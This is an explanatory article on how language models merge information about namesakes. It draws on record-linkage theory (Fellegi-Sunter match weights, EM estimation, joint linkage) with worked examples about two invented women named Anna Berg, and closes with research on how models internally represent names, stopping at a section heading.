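# When language models merge different people: entity conflation and what record linkage teaches about it

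## What it means to merge two people

Entity conflation is the error of treating information about two different people as if it concerned one. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, make this error when an answer about one person contains facts that belong to another. Often the two people share a name, and shared names are common. In MEDLINE, a database of life science articles, over two thirds of authors share a name with at least one other author, and one count found 15,980 articles under the name "J. Lee". *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (Binette and Steorts, 2022), a review of the statistical work on the problem, gives both figures.

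Statisticians call that work record linkage, which means deciding which records in one or more files concern the same person when no shared identifier exists. They have had a measure of false merges since the 1950s and a full theory since 1969. Language models make similar errors, but the theory may not carry over to them, because a model acquires facts very differently from a registry office.

### How a language model comes to hold facts about people

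A language model learns by predicting the next word, or fragment of a word, in a very large body of text. Training adjusts the model's numerical weights to improve these predictions. A hospital database has a numbered row for each patient, but the model receives no such list of people, and a name is spelled the same whichever person the writer meant. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) calls the resulting problem structural, because models train on strings of characters without stable identifiers for the things those strings denote.

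Language models learn facts about individuals late in training. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained a small model on biographies of invented people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, major, employer and place of residence. The model first learned general statistics, such as which birthplaces are common. Its performance then stayed flat for a long time, at the best level possible without knowing anything about any individual. It began to connect particular names with particular values only after this plateau, whose length grew almost in proportion to the number of people. One explanation the researchers offer is that a model needs several biographies of the same person before it has evidence that the values belong to that person.

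Every invented person in that experiment had a unique name. In real text, several biographies under one name may describe two people, and the name alone isn't enough to tell them apart. Training rewards the model for associating a name and its surroundings with the words that follow.

Parametric memory is what a model can state from its trained weights, without documents in the prompt. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and distinguished encoding a fact from knowing it. A model encodes a fact if it can supply the missing piece when the prompt contains the original passage up to that point. It knows the fact if it can also answer questions about it in different phrasings and in both directions (where did the band first play, and which band first played there). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts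 but could not recall 25–33% of them without first generating intermediate reasoning. Encoding differed by a few percentage points between popular and obscure facts, while recall often differed by more than 25%. A model can therefore encode a detail about an obscure person and still fail to recall it when the prompt contains little more than a name.

Such a person is a long-tail person, meaning someone about whom the training data holds few documents. The term has no fixed threshold, and *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of the research, found no agreed definition, though most of the research starts from how often something occurs in the text. Hu and colleagues extracted 38.4 million statements from GPT-5.1 and found that 83.6% of the people, places and other things in them occurred fewer than five times, and more than half occurred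 once.

Facts can also reach an answer through retrieval, in which the system fetches documents, for instance by web search, and places them in the prompt before the model answers. If the search returns pages about two namesakes (different people with the same name), the model has to keep the two people apart as it reads. An investigator can later open those pages to see where each fact came from, whereas a merge in parametric memory leaves no pages to check.

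### Conflation and the errors that resemble it

Chiang and Lee (2024) gave the language model Llama-2-13b-chat passages from Wikipedia and asked it for a biography of Dick Hanley. The model wrote that he was born in 1936 and died in 1970, combining the birth date of a swimmer with the death date of a different Dick Hanley, from American football. Their paper, *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, uses this example to show why ordinary fact-checking misses conflation. FActScore, a common measure of accuracy, splits a text into single claims and checks each one against Wikipedia. The biography scored 100% because every claim was true of some Dick Hanley, even though no single person fit all of them.

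Chiang and Lee's own score adds the condition that all claims a reader would take to be about one individual must hold for a single person in the reference source. When human annotators checked 100 biographies per model, Llama-2-13b-chat fell from 94.8% on the old score to 78.4% on the new one, and the ChatGPT of early 2023 fell from 98.3% to 92.1%. These models are too old to tell us much about present rates. But the gap between the two scores is still useful as a definition, because it is roughly the share of claims that are true of a namesake and false of the person the text appears to describe.

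A fabricated fact, by contrast, is true of nobody. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a model three times for the first author's birthday and received 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. A person's name doesn't predict their birthday, so a model that has not retained the date can only produce a plausible one. Their analysis shows that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a model with no further training should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong.

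Fabrication and conflation can be hard to tell apart. Another Adam Kalai may well have been born on 3 July. Showing that a wrong date came from a merge requires finding the namesake it belongs to, which is often impossible for obscure people. Some apparent fabrications are probably conflations with a person nobody looked up.

In a substitution, the model accurately describes the wrong namesake. A user asks about a lawyer and receives an accurate life of a chemist with the same name. The answer describes only one person, but a user who does not notice the error will attribute the chemist's life to the lawyer. *AmbigDocs* (Lee, Ye and Choi, 2024) tests models with questions such as where Michael Jordan was educated, paired with documents about several Michael Jordans. It distinguishes a merged answer, which gives several people's facts without saying whose they are, from an ambiguous one, which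 gives a single fact without saying which Michael Jordan it concerns. A substitution would normally count as ambiguous. Lee and colleagues consider the merged answer the worst outcome, and they concede that an ambiguous answer can serve the user well when one namesake is far more prominent than the rest.

The opposite of conflation is a split, or missed match, which treats information about one person as if it concerned two. A chemist who publishes under a new surname after marrying may appear in a model's answers as two chemists, each with only part of the career. Hu and colleagues describe the same error with countries. In a database that used bare strings as identifiers, variant names gave the eurozone 365 members. Their improved method reduced the number to 30, but the correct number is 21.

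A model can also have the right person but get a fact about them wrong, as when it names an employer the chemist left two years ago. Only one person is involved, so being better at telling people apart would not prevent the mistake.

The earlier conflations all involved a shared name, but people can also be merged through shared context. Martin Bernklau, a German journalist, had reported on trials for years when he typed his name and location into Microsoft's Copilot. According to Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024), the chatbot described him as an escapee from a psychiatric institution, a convicted child abuser and a conman who preyed on widowers. These were the crimes of defendants he had written about. Ibrahim (2026), in *AI chatbot falsely accuses journalist of crimes*, adds that Copilot also gave out his address and telephone number. Bernklau's name appeared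 alongside the crimes because he had reported on them, and Copilot misidentified him as the culprit. A better list of namesakes would not have prevented this, because the error does not require a second Martin Bernklau.

A model can also merge two people whose names are not identical. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) tested current models on slightly altered names of public figures. Claude Sonnet 5.5 mapped the altered name to the real public figure in 66.0% of cases, GPT-5.6 Luna in 79.2% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 95.3%. With made-up control names, the same models' answers included a claim to know the person in 5.1%, 14.5% and 19.9% of cases. The mapping is what the user wants if they mistyped a politician's name, but it is a false merge if the altered name belongs to somebody else. The name alone is not enough to tell which has happened, a problem the first record linkers also faced.

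### Record linkage

The term "record linkage" goes back to a 1946 article by Halbert Dunn, who wrote that "Each person in the world creates a Book of Life." The pages are the records of birth, marriage, illness and death, and record linkage binds them into one volume. Dunn saw this as a matter of logistics, as Binette and Steorts note, because he expected birth certificate numbers to connect the records. When files have no such number, linking them means inferring which records belong to the same person.

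The first computer solution came in 1959 from a Canadian group who wanted, among other things, to learn what people exposed to low levels of radiation eventually died of. In *Automatic Linkage of Vital Records*, Newcombe, Kennedy and colleagues looked for the parents' marriage for each of the 34,138 births registered in British Columbia in 1955, among 114,471 marriages from 1946 to 1955. The files had no common identifier, and about one in ten of the true links for live births contained a discrepancy, such as a respelled surname or a wrong birthplace.

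Their program reduced each surname to a phonetic code, so that spelling variants would usually match, and compared a birth only with marriages that had the same pair of codes for husband and wife. It then compared the remaining items, including full surnames, initials, birthplaces and, where available, ages. Each agreement raised a running score and each disagreement lowered it, by an amount that depended on how much more often that result occurred in true links than in accidental pairings. Agreement that one spouse was born in Switzerland and the other in New Zealand is strong evidence that the records belong to the same couple, while agreement that both were born in British Columbia is weak evidence, since most couples in the file could have those birthplaces.

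By their own check, the method found about 98.3% of the possible links, and about 0.7% of the links it made were false. Adding one more item, age, reduced the number of false links in a sample of 2,174 from 26 to 4.

Ten years later Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter, of Canada's Dominion Bureau of Statistics, turned this practice into a theory. Fellegi and Sunter, in *Theory for Record Linkage*, begin with people and treat a record as the product of a process that leaves things out and gets things wrong. Two different people can therefore give rise to identical records, and one person can give rise to two records that disagree. A linkage rule sees only the result of comparing two records. It then has three options: link them, leave them unlinked, or set them aside as a possible link, a pair whose evidence is too weak to settle the matter either way. Two errors can follow:

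- a false match, with probability μ = P(link | the records concern different people)
- a missed match, with probability λ = P(non-link | the records concern the same person)

For language models, a false match is called conflation and a missed match is called a split. Fellegi and Sunter look for the rule that holds both error rates at chosen levels while leaving the fewest pairs undecided, since a clerk has to review each of these "possible links" by hand. They prove that the best rule ranks pairs by match weight, the logarithm of how many times more likely the observed comparison is if the records describe one person than if they describe two. Two thresholds then divide the ranking into links, possible links and non-links.

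The condition in the first probability matters because nearly all possible pairs are not genuine. Newcombe's files contain about 3.9 billion possible pairs of a birth and a marriage, of which at most 34,138 can be genuine. If a program compared all of them, a μ of one in a million would still yield some 3,900 false links. An error rate that sounds negligible for a single pair can therefore merge many families across a whole file.

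### Two women named Anna Berg

An invented example illustrates the comparison with language models. One Anna Berg is a chemist in Uppsala, born in 1971, and another is a lawyer in Malmö, born in 1984. Six documents mention the name. Birth year, city and occupation are the distinguishing details, and some documents omit them.

| Document | Birth year | City | Occupation | Whom it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
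| University staff page | 1971 | Uppsala | chemist | the chemist |
| Report of a research prize | missing | Uppsala | chemist | the chemist |
| News item on a patent trial | missing | missing | missing | the chemist |
| Law firm profile | 1984 | Malmö | lawyer | the lawyer |
| Interview about tenancy law | missing | Malmö | lawyer | the lawyer |
| Results of a road race | 1984 | missing | missing | the lawyer |

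The last column gives the true identities, which are not available to a linkage program or a language model. The news item is hard to match because it reports only that Anna Berg spoke at a trial over a solvent patent, where she could be a chemist appearing as an expert witness or a lawyer appearing as counsel. If the race results left out the year of birth, their record would be identical to the news item's, a name and three blanks, even though the two concern different women.

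Six documents make fifteen pairs. In six of the pairs, both documents describe the same woman, and in the other nine they describe different women. A linkage program would label each pair a match or a non-match, so anyone could count the false matches and the missed ones. A language model that trains on the same documents only adjusts its weights, one passage at a time, to predict the words around "Anna Berg" a little better. If it later outputs that Anna Berg, the Uppsala chemist, was born in 1984, it has in effect joined the race results or the law firm's profile to the staff page, without ever comparing those documents or labeling them a match.

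A verdict that nobody asked for can still be read off from a model's behavior, at least in principle. Kalai and colleagues turn any text generator into a classifier by counting a statement as valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where E is the set of plausible false statements. They then prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ,

where V is the set of valid statements and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from being calibrated. For facts like birthdays both corrections are small, so a model that cannot tell true statements from false ones must generate false ones at about twice the rate at which it misclassifies them. "Anna Berg, the chemist, was born in 1984" belongs to E. Whether the model gives it a low enough probability is, in a roundabout way, a verdict on whether the chemist and the runner are one person. The theorem covers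 errors of every kind, though, and does not single out merges. To read it as a statement about linkage is an extension that its proof does not supply.

Hu and colleagues put the missing decision back when they build a database from a model's own statements. For each new mention of a name, their program shows a model the source statement and short descriptions of similar entries already in the database. The model must pick an entry, answer that none fits, or say it is unsure, which is close to Fellegi and Sunter's three options. In a manual check, 98 of 100 merges under an identical name were correct, as were all 100 sampled separations. A version that matched only the name string merged 131,990 distinct things under 41,275 shared names. Most of these were not people, and the errors came from the database's use of names as identifiers, so the figure does not measure merging in the weights.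 Still, the results suggest that models can often tell namesakes apart when someone asks them to and supplies the context, but a user who simply asks about Anna Berg does neither.

Some of the theory should still apply despite this difference. The strength of a shared name as evidence that two records describe the same person depends on how many people have it, regardless of who or what reads the documents. The thresholds, the two error rates and the set of undecided pairs may not carry over, because they depend on a step in which something compares two records and decides whether they match. It is an open question what, if anything, does this in a system that only produces the next word.

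## Match weights: how much evidence a shared name gives

The match weight for a shared name is a number that measures how strongly the name suggests that two documents concern the same person. A linkage program adds it to the weights for birth year, city and occupation, and uses the sum to calculate the probability of a match. A language model has no good grounds for being more certain than these details allow, however it processes them.

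### From a comparison to a weight

A linkage program first compares two records field by field. Fellegi and Sunter call the list of results the comparison vector and write it γ. For the university staff page and the report of a research prize, γ shows only that the name, city and occupation agree and that the birth year is missing from one record, and the program ignores everything else in the documents.

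Each field has two probabilities. The m-probability is the chance that the field agrees when two records describe the same person, and the u-probability is the chance that it agrees when they describe different people. *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to the British Ministry of Justice's free linkage software, Splink, treats m as a measure of data quality and u as a measure of coincidence. If 2% of birth dates contain an error, m for birth date is about 0.98. If people's ages range evenly over some 30 years, there are about 10,000 possible birth dates, so u is about 0.0001. For sex, u is about 0.5, because two different people have the same sex about half the time. Kamat and Gutman (2024), in *Analysis of Linked Files*, associate unreliable fields (low m) with missed matches, and fields on which different people often agree (high u) with false matches.

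Agreement on a field is m/u times as likely for one person as for two. For disagreement the ratio is (1 − m)/(1 − u). Taking logarithms to base 2 gives the weights in bits:

- agreement: log₂(m/u)
- disagreement: log₂((1 − m)/(1 − u))

A weight of one bit doubles the odds of a match, and a weight of minus one bit halves them. When m is larger than u, agreement has a positive weight and disagreement has a negative one.

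To combine the fields, Fellegi and Sunter assume conditional independence. Among pairs of records that concern the same person, agreement on one field must make agreement on another neither more nor less likely, and the same must hold among pairs that concern different people. The probability of the whole vector is then the product of the probabilities for its fields, and the logarithms add up:

W = log₂(m(γ)/u(γ)) = w(name) + w(birth year) + w(city) + w(occupation)

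With this assumption, the program also needs only 40 weights for four fields with ten possible results each, rather than one for each of the 10,000 combinations.

W measures the evidence from the comparison. The probability of a match also depends on how common matches were to begin with, and Bayes' rule combines the two:

posterior odds = prior odds × m(γ)/u(γ)

When match weights are in bits, we add the base-2 logarithm of the prior odds to their sum. Odds of O correspond to a probability of O/(1 + O). Fellegi and Sunter's decision rule doesn't use the prior, because it limits the error rates separately among true matches and among non-matches. But we need the prior to estimate the probability that two mentions of Anna Berg refer to the same person.

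In an example from the Splink guide, the prior contributes −6.67 bits. The first name adds 4.74 and the surname adds 6.49. The date of birth and city count against the match, subtracting 1.97 and 1.12, but the email address more than offsets them by adding 8.00. The total is 9.48 bits, which corresponds to a match probability of about 99.9%.

A missing field usually gets a weight of zero. Fellegi and Sunter derive this from the assumption that the chance of an omission doesn't depend on the name or on whether the records match. A blank is then equally likely whether the records describe the same person or different people, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and its logarithm, the weight, is 0. *Bayesian Estimation of Bipartite Matchings for Record Linkage* (Sadinle, 2016) makes a similar assumption, that comparisons are missing at random, which allows the missing comparisons to be left out of the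 calculation.

Giving missing information a weight of zero is often reasonable for a form with fixed boxes. It is less reasonable for prose, because writers choose what to mention. A long profile of a chemist with no mention of a Nobel Prize is probably not about a laureate of the same name, and a weight of zero discards that evidence.

### Anna Berg among a million documents

Suppose a program compares a full description of the Uppsala chemist with a million other documents, exactly one of which is also about her. The prior odds are 1 to 999,999, or −19.9 bits. Suppose also that one person in a thousand shares her name. The other values of m and u in the table are also invented, but their order is realistic. City has the lowest m because people move.

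| Evidence | m | u | Weight (bits) | Running total | Match probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | | | −19.9 | −19.9 | 0.0001% |
| Name agrees | 0.95 | 0.001 | +9.9 | −10.0 | 0.1% |
| Birth year agrees | 0.95 | 0.02 | +5.6 | −4.5 | 4% |
| Occupation agrees | 0.90 | 0.03 | +4.9 | +0.4 | 58% |
| City agrees | 0.80 | 0.05 | +4.0 | +4.4 | 96% |

The shared name makes a match 950 times more likely than before, but the probability is still only about 0.1%. Among a million documents about other people, about a thousand will have the name by coincidence, and the one true match has it with probability 0.95. A program that merged on the name alone would therefore be wrong about a thousand times for every time it was right.

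If only one person in a million had the name, agreement on it would give 19.9 bits of evidence, and the probability of a match would be about 49%. There would be about one coincidental namesake on average, so the true match and the false one would be roughly equally likely. Agreement on birth year as well would raise the probability to 98%. With the common name, the probability stays below that even when birth year, occupation and city all agree.

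One disagreement can cancel most of this evidence. If the name, occupation and city agree but one document gives 1971 and the other 1984, the birth year contributes log₂(0.05/0.98), or −4.3 bits, instead of +5.6, and the probability falls from 96% to about 2%. A different city is weaker evidence against a match, at −2.2 bits, because the same woman may have moved. If only the city differs, the probability is 22%.

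The same weights and prior give match probabilities for pairs of the six documents about the two Anna Bergs. The staff page and the prize report share a name, an occupation and a city, but one has no birth year, so the probability that they match is 31%. The law firm's profile and the race results share a name and a birth year, which gives 4%. The staff page and the news item share only the name, which gives 0.1%. All three pairs are true matches. The staff page and the law firm's profile share the name but disagree on three other details, which almost exactly cancels the weight of the name and returns the probability to one in a million. These details are therefore good at distinguishing the chemist from the lawyer, but often too sparse to show that two documents describe the same person.

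An exact birth date would provide far more evidence than a birth year. With Splink's u of 0.0001 and an m of 0.95, it adds 13.2 bits, nearly as much as year, occupation and city combined. Together, the common name and the exact date give a 90% probability of a match.

The prior also depends on the size of the collection. If the collection held a billion documents instead of a million, and still only one concerned the chemist, the prior would drop by another ten bits. Agreement on all four fields would then give a probability of about 2% instead of 96%. For a celebrity, the number of true matches grows with the collection and offsets this effect, but for a long-tail person it may not. Each doubling of the unrelated documents lowers the prior by one bit, so reaching the same probability takes more or better details. Binette and Steorts describe a consistent theoretical result by Johndrow and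 colleagues, that in certain settings accurate linkage is impossible unless the number of attributes grows with the number of records, though logarithmic growth may be enough.

### Common names and rare ones

A single u for all names is too crude, so Fellegi and Sunter give each name its own weight. Let p be the share of the population with a certain surname, and let c be the chance that neither record omits or misspells the surname and that it hasn't changed between them. If the records concern the same person, both show the surname with probability p × c. If they concern two people, the probability is p² × c. The ratio is 1/p, so the weight is log₂(1/p). c cancels because errors and name changes prevent true and accidental agreements equally often.

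The same reasoning applies to any field whose values are unevenly distributed. Splink's *Term-Frequency Adjustments* uses the example of a prison population in which men outnumber women ten to one. Although the field is equally accurate for both sexes, agreement on "male" is worth about 0.1 bits by this formula, while agreement on "female" is worth 3.5.

Very rare values need some caution because they may be typing errors. For example, a few records may misspell the first name Siobhan as "Siohban". If the program treats the misspelling as a real, extremely rare name, two women whose names were mistyped the same way will get an enormous weight. Splink therefore lets users set a minimum for u, for instance 0.001, which caps the weight at about ten bits. The cap also reduces the weight of names that really are that rare, so it prevents some false matches but causes the program to miss some true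 ones.

The average match weight is small in populations with few surnames. If a surname has frequency p, two people chosen at random both have it with probability p², and adding up p² over all surnames gives the chance that they share one. Population geneticists call this chance isonymy, and in record linkage it is the average u. In China, 1.28 billion people share 7,184 surnames. Shi, Li and colleagues found in *Regional surname affinity* (2018) that isonymy averaged 0.0365 within a prefecture, an administrative area of about 3.5 million people. A prefecture has 1,313 surnames on average, but they distinguish people only about as well as 30 equally common ones would.

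For South Korea, *Verification of De-Identification Techniques for Personal Information Using Tree-Based Methods* lists Kim at 21.56% of the population, Lee at 14.74% and Park at 8.46%. Squaring and adding all the shares it lists gives an isonymy of about 0.086. *Surnames and Y-Chromosomal Markers Reveal Low Relationships in Southern Spain* gives about 0.0043 for the first of a Spaniard's two surnames. That figure counts only the 100 most common names, but the rest would add little.

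| Population | Chance that two people share a surname | Average weight, log₂(1/u) |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 0.086 | 3.5 bits |
| China, within a prefecture | 0.0365 | 4.8 bits |
| Spain, first surname | 0.0043 | 7.9 bits |

A shared surname therefore gives about four bits less evidence in South Korea than in Spain, a difference roughly equal to the weight of a matching city in the Anna Berg example. For two people named Kim, the surname's weight is only 2.2 bits. A program that used the Spanish average instead would overstate the odds of a match fiftyfold.

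Given names make up part of the difference, but only if the documents contain them in full. *Stability and Longevity in the Publication Careers of U.S. Doctorate Recipients* notes that 86% of publishing researchers in Norway have a unique combination of surname and initials, compared with only about a third in Québec. Romanization also loses information. The Chinese surnames 张 and 章 both become Zhang, so the weight of a shared "Zhang" has to reflect how many people have either name.

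Researchers can avoid false merges by studying only people with unusual names, but this changes the population they study. *Stability and Longevity* follows doctorate recipients whose names occurred only once in a database of dissertations, and it removes surnames that are very common in a citation index. It acknowledges that this probably underrepresents groups with many common names, such as people from East Asia. Testing language models only on people with unique names would create the same gap and leave out the people most likely to be conflated.

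### Estimating m and u without known matches

The weights require m and u, but two unlinked files don't show which pairs are true matches. Fellegi and Sunter's first method estimates them from name frequencies in the population or the files, and from error rates known from earlier experience. Their second method uses only the patterns of agreement in the files.

Let q be the unknown share of pairs that are true matches. The frequency of each pattern is then a mixture:

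P(γ) = q × m(γ) + (1 − q) × u(γ)

The program can count how often each pattern of agreement occurs. If the fields are independent within each group, agreements tend to occur together only because the pairs are a mixture of true matches, which agree on nearly everything, and other pairs, which agree on very little. Three yes-or-no fields have eight possible patterns, whose frequencies add up to one, so the counts give seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns (three m's, three u's and q), and Fellegi and Sunter solve the seven equations directly. The method needs at least three fields because two would give only three numbers for five unknowns.

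Later programs generally use expectation-maximization (EM), which handles more fields. It starts from rough guesses for q, m and u and improves them by repeating two steps. The first step computes each pair's match probability from the current guesses, using the same formula as in the Anna Berg example. The second treats these probabilities as fractional labels and recalculates q, m and u.

For example, three of five pairs might agree on birth year and have current match probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, while the two that disagree have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1. Together the five pairs count as 2.0 matches, of which 1.6 agree on birth year, so the new m is 1.6/2.0 = 0.8. They also count as 3.0 non-matches, of which 1.4 agree, so the new u is 1.4/3.0, or about 0.47. The new q is 2.0/5 = 0.4. The program repeats both steps for all fields until the values stop changing.

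According to Binette and Steorts, William Winkler proposed this use of EM in 1988, and Matthew Jaro did so independently in 1989. Jaro used it to match a test census of Tampa, Florida, to a separate survey that checked the census's coverage. u is easier to estimate, because almost all random pairs are non-matches. In a small example from Splink, 77 of 190 possible pairs share a first name, which gives a u of about 0.41 without knowledge of the true matches.

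However, EM always finds two groups, even when the files have no people in common (Sadinle; Farley and Gutman, 2020, *A Bayesian Approach to Linking Data Without Unique Identifiers*). These groups are not guaranteed to be matches and non-matches, and could instead be pairs from the same town and pairs from different towns. Sadinle lists conditions for EM to work well, which Winkler drew from experience with large files at the US Census Bureau. Matches should make up more than 5% of the pairs and be well separated from the rest, typing errors should be rare, and there should be enough fields for some to compensate for errors in others.

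The Anna Berg example falls far short of the first condition. Even if the program keeps only documents with her name, about 0.1% are true matches. Restricting comparisons this way, known as blocking in record linkage, also changes the estimates. Murray (2016), in *Probabilistic Record Linkage and Deduplication after Indexing, Blocking, and Filtering*, explains that the remaining non-matches tend to be more alike than random pairs, so u has to describe only those non-matches.

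### When the fields are not independent

The jump from 58% to 96% in the Anna Berg example came from treating a shared city and a shared occupation as independent evidence. But occupations cluster in certain places. A university town has more chemists than a fishing port, so two different chemists are more likely to live in the same city than two random people. Suppose that 15% of pairs of different people who share this occupation also share a city, instead of 5%. Agreement on city is then worth log₂(0.8/0.15), or 2.4 bits, instead of 4.0. The probability of a match falls to 88%, and the risk of a false merge almost triples, from 4% to 12%.

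Dependence can also raise m, since someone who has kept the same job has probably stayed in the same city, and this would partly offset the loss. But m for city can rise only from 0.8 to 1, which adds at most 0.3 bits, while u can rise twentyfold. So when agreements tend to occur together, the sum will usually overstate the evidence for a match.

Disagreements can also have a common cause. If the chemist marries, takes a new surname and moves, one event changes both her name and her city. The program subtracts a full weight for each disagreement and may treat her records as belonging to two people.

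First names and surnames are also not independent. Splink notes that "Mohammed Khan" is a fairly common full name, although neither part is especially frequent in its data. As an invented example, if 1% of people had the first name and 1% had the surname, independence would predict that one person in 10,000 had both. If the true figure were one in 1,000, adding the separate weights would overstate the evidence by 3.3 bits. Splink recommends using the frequency of the full name when it matches exactly, and the frequencies of the separate parts only when it doesn't. This correction is especially useful for people from communities where certain combinations are popular.

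Fellegi and Sunter warn that if the fields are dependent, the weights may no longer be interpretable as probabilities, but they believe that the linkage itself is "quite robust" if the files contain enough identifying information. Later evidence partly supports them. Binette and Steorts describe a comparison by Xu and colleagues (2019), in which models that allowed for dependence were more accurate than the simpler model when the fields distinguished people poorly, but only about as accurate when the fields distinguished people well.

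That helps little in cases like Anna Berg's, where a document may give only a common name, a city and an occupation. A program can also rank pairs correctly but give them the wrong probabilities. Binette and Steorts report that, in practice, linkage often does not achieve the error rates the model predicts. For the 1990 US census, staff set the cutoffs by looking through lists of candidate pairs.

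One remedy is to add the dependence to the model. A log-linear model, for example, can include a term for how much more often city and occupation agree together than their separate rates predict. But the files alone can't determine every possible dependence. Four yes-or-no fields supply 15 independent frequencies. The independence model has nine unknowns, while a model that gives every pattern its own m and u has 31. Someone has to choose which dependences to include or supply pairs already known to match or not.

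Benjamin Tepping proposed a more direct method in 1968. For each pattern of agreement, people review a sample of pairs and count the true matches. If 30 of 50 sampled pairs are true matches, the estimated probability of a match for that pattern is 60%, whether or not the fields are independent. Four yes-or-no fields give a manageable 16 patterns, but ten give 1,024. Reviewers must also have enough other information to tell whether each pair matches. Fellegi and Sunter doubted that this method would often be practical but thought it could be a useful check on the assumptions.

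### Linking whole files jointly

Even perfect weights for single pairs can produce contradictions. Say the two Anna Bergs had a very rare name, held by one person in ten million, and the prior stayed at one in a million. The news item on the patent trial contains only the name, so it would match the staff page and the law firm's profile with a probability of 90% each. Yet the staff page and the profile give different birth years, cities and occupations, and would match with a probability of only 1%. If the program accepted both 90% links, it would group all three documents and merge the chemist with the lawyer.

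The mistake is to treat the links as independent. If the staff page and the profile describe different women, the news item can be about at most one of them. It could be about the chemist, the lawyer or a third person, with relative odds of 9.5, 9.5 and 1. The probabilities are about 48%, 48% and 5%, which are too low to accept either link.

For two files without duplicates, Jaro's program chooses links jointly. It looks for the set of links with the largest total weight in which each record has at most one partner. It then applies Fellegi and Sunter's rule to the chosen pairs, since some may still have very low weights. Sadinle proves that the set with the largest total weight is the most likely linkage under conditional independence. But this set is a single answer and does not show which links are doubtful.

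Bayesian models instead compute probabilities for complete sets of links between files. Sadinle's program starts with no links and repeatedly goes through the records in one file. For each record, it draws a partner at random from the free records in the other file, with chances proportional to 2 to the power of the match weight in bits. It may also draw no partner, which is more likely when few records currently have one. It also updates m and u in each round. After many rounds, the share of rounds in which two records were partners estimates the probability that they match, given everything else in the files.

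The prior still matters in these models. Sadinle finds that if the program treats every possible linkage as equally likely in advance, it makes more false matches when the files have few people in common. In effect, it accepts matches on too little evidence, the same mistake as leaving out the −19.9 bits for Anna Berg. With a prior that takes the number of matches into account, his method outperformed the traditional approach in simulations. He also used it to join two lists of people killed in El Salvador's civil war.

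Limiting each record to one match is wrong for web pages, because many pages may describe the same person. Another group of models assigns each record to an unobserved individual instead of linking it to another record. Two records match if they belong to the same individual, so the links can't contradict each other. However, these models need a lot of computation. According to Binette and Steorts, a version that runs more than 200 times faster than its predecessor can handle hundreds of thousands of records, while an efficient program for the pairwise model merges millions on a laptop. Language models train on far larger collections of text.

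Joint models can also use details that appear in only one of the files. The usual comparison counts only the name in the news item and ignores the solvent patent at issue in the trial. Farley and Gutman's program can learn how a field in one file relates to a different field in the other. If a chemist were four times as likely as a lawyer to speak at a trial over such a patent, the item would favor the chemist by two bits and raise her probability from 48% to about 76%. Language models learn such associations in training, between far more details than any linkage file has fields.

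## How context keeps namesakes apart inside a model

A linkage program computes a match weight that anyone can read, but a language model has no number with that label. Researchers have looked for an equivalent in the numbers a model computes when it processes a name, and in how it behaves when a text contradicts or omits what it has learned about a famous person.

### From tokens to a name

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Llama-2 7B, a 2023 model from Meta, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. In each layer, attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's vector, and a small neural network (an MLP) then transforms each vector separately.

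Before the first layer, a token's vector depends only on the token itself, so "Berg" starts with the same vector in "Anna Berg" as in "Alban Berg", the composer. Any information specific to one person has to come from other tokens through attention.

In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) followed this process by taking the vector for the last token of a name at a chosen layer and inserting it into a second prompt, in place of a dummy word. The second prompt listed other names with short descriptions, so that the model, Vicuna 13B, would continue with a description of whatever the vector represented. With "Diana, Princess of Wales", vectors from the first two layers produced "Country in the United Kingdom", which fits only the word "Wales". The vector from layer 4 produced a title held by queens, and the one from layer 5 produced a title for the wife of the Prince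 of Wales. The description did not fit Diana herself until layer 6.

They repeated this with the 200 most popular and 200 least popular subjects in a set of factual questions. The descriptions grew more similar to Wikipedia's over about the first five layers, but those of the least popular subjects remained much less similar. The layers that process the second prompt can add their own information, so these descriptions show what a model can derive from a vector, not necessarily what the vector contains.

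In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) found signs of the same process in two Llama models. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to recover neighboring tokens from a token's vector. The probes' accuracy dropped sharply within a few layers at the last token of a known name or title, but not at other tokens. The researchers suggest that the model overwrites "Star" and "Wars" as it forms a representation of *Star Wars*. They tested only subjects that the models knew, so it is unclear whether the same happens with an obscure chemist's name.

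The overwriting is also incomplete. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, tested whether a model can reproduce a full name from the vector of its last token. They left the models unchanged and trained only one extra input vector per layer to serve as the prompt. The best result was 65% of names reproduced exactly, rising to 93% when the model could also attend to the original sentence. With random three-token sequences in place of names, the figures were 9% and 19%, so models seem to treat names as units. A name's frequency in a large training collection mattered more than its number of tokens. For a rare name, the last token may therefore hold only part of it, and the model has to attend to earlier tokens for the rest.

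Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced the mechanism in more detail using artificially split English words. In the second layer of Llama-2 7B, attention passes a weak signal from the first fragment to the last, and the MLP combines it with the last fragment. When they ran the model on "err" + "or" but substituted the attention output from "po" + "or", the later layers represented "poor" instead of "error". Across twelve models, assembling a word took one to five layers in models that encode word order in the now common way and five to ten in models that use an older method. Their experiments require words that also exist as single tokens, which excludes most full names.

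A name alone doesn't separate namesakes, because the names of two women called Anna Berg consist of the same tokens. If the preceding text is also the same, the model computes exactly the same vector for both. These models read from left to right, so only words before the name can make the vectors differ.

### Mentions as points to cluster

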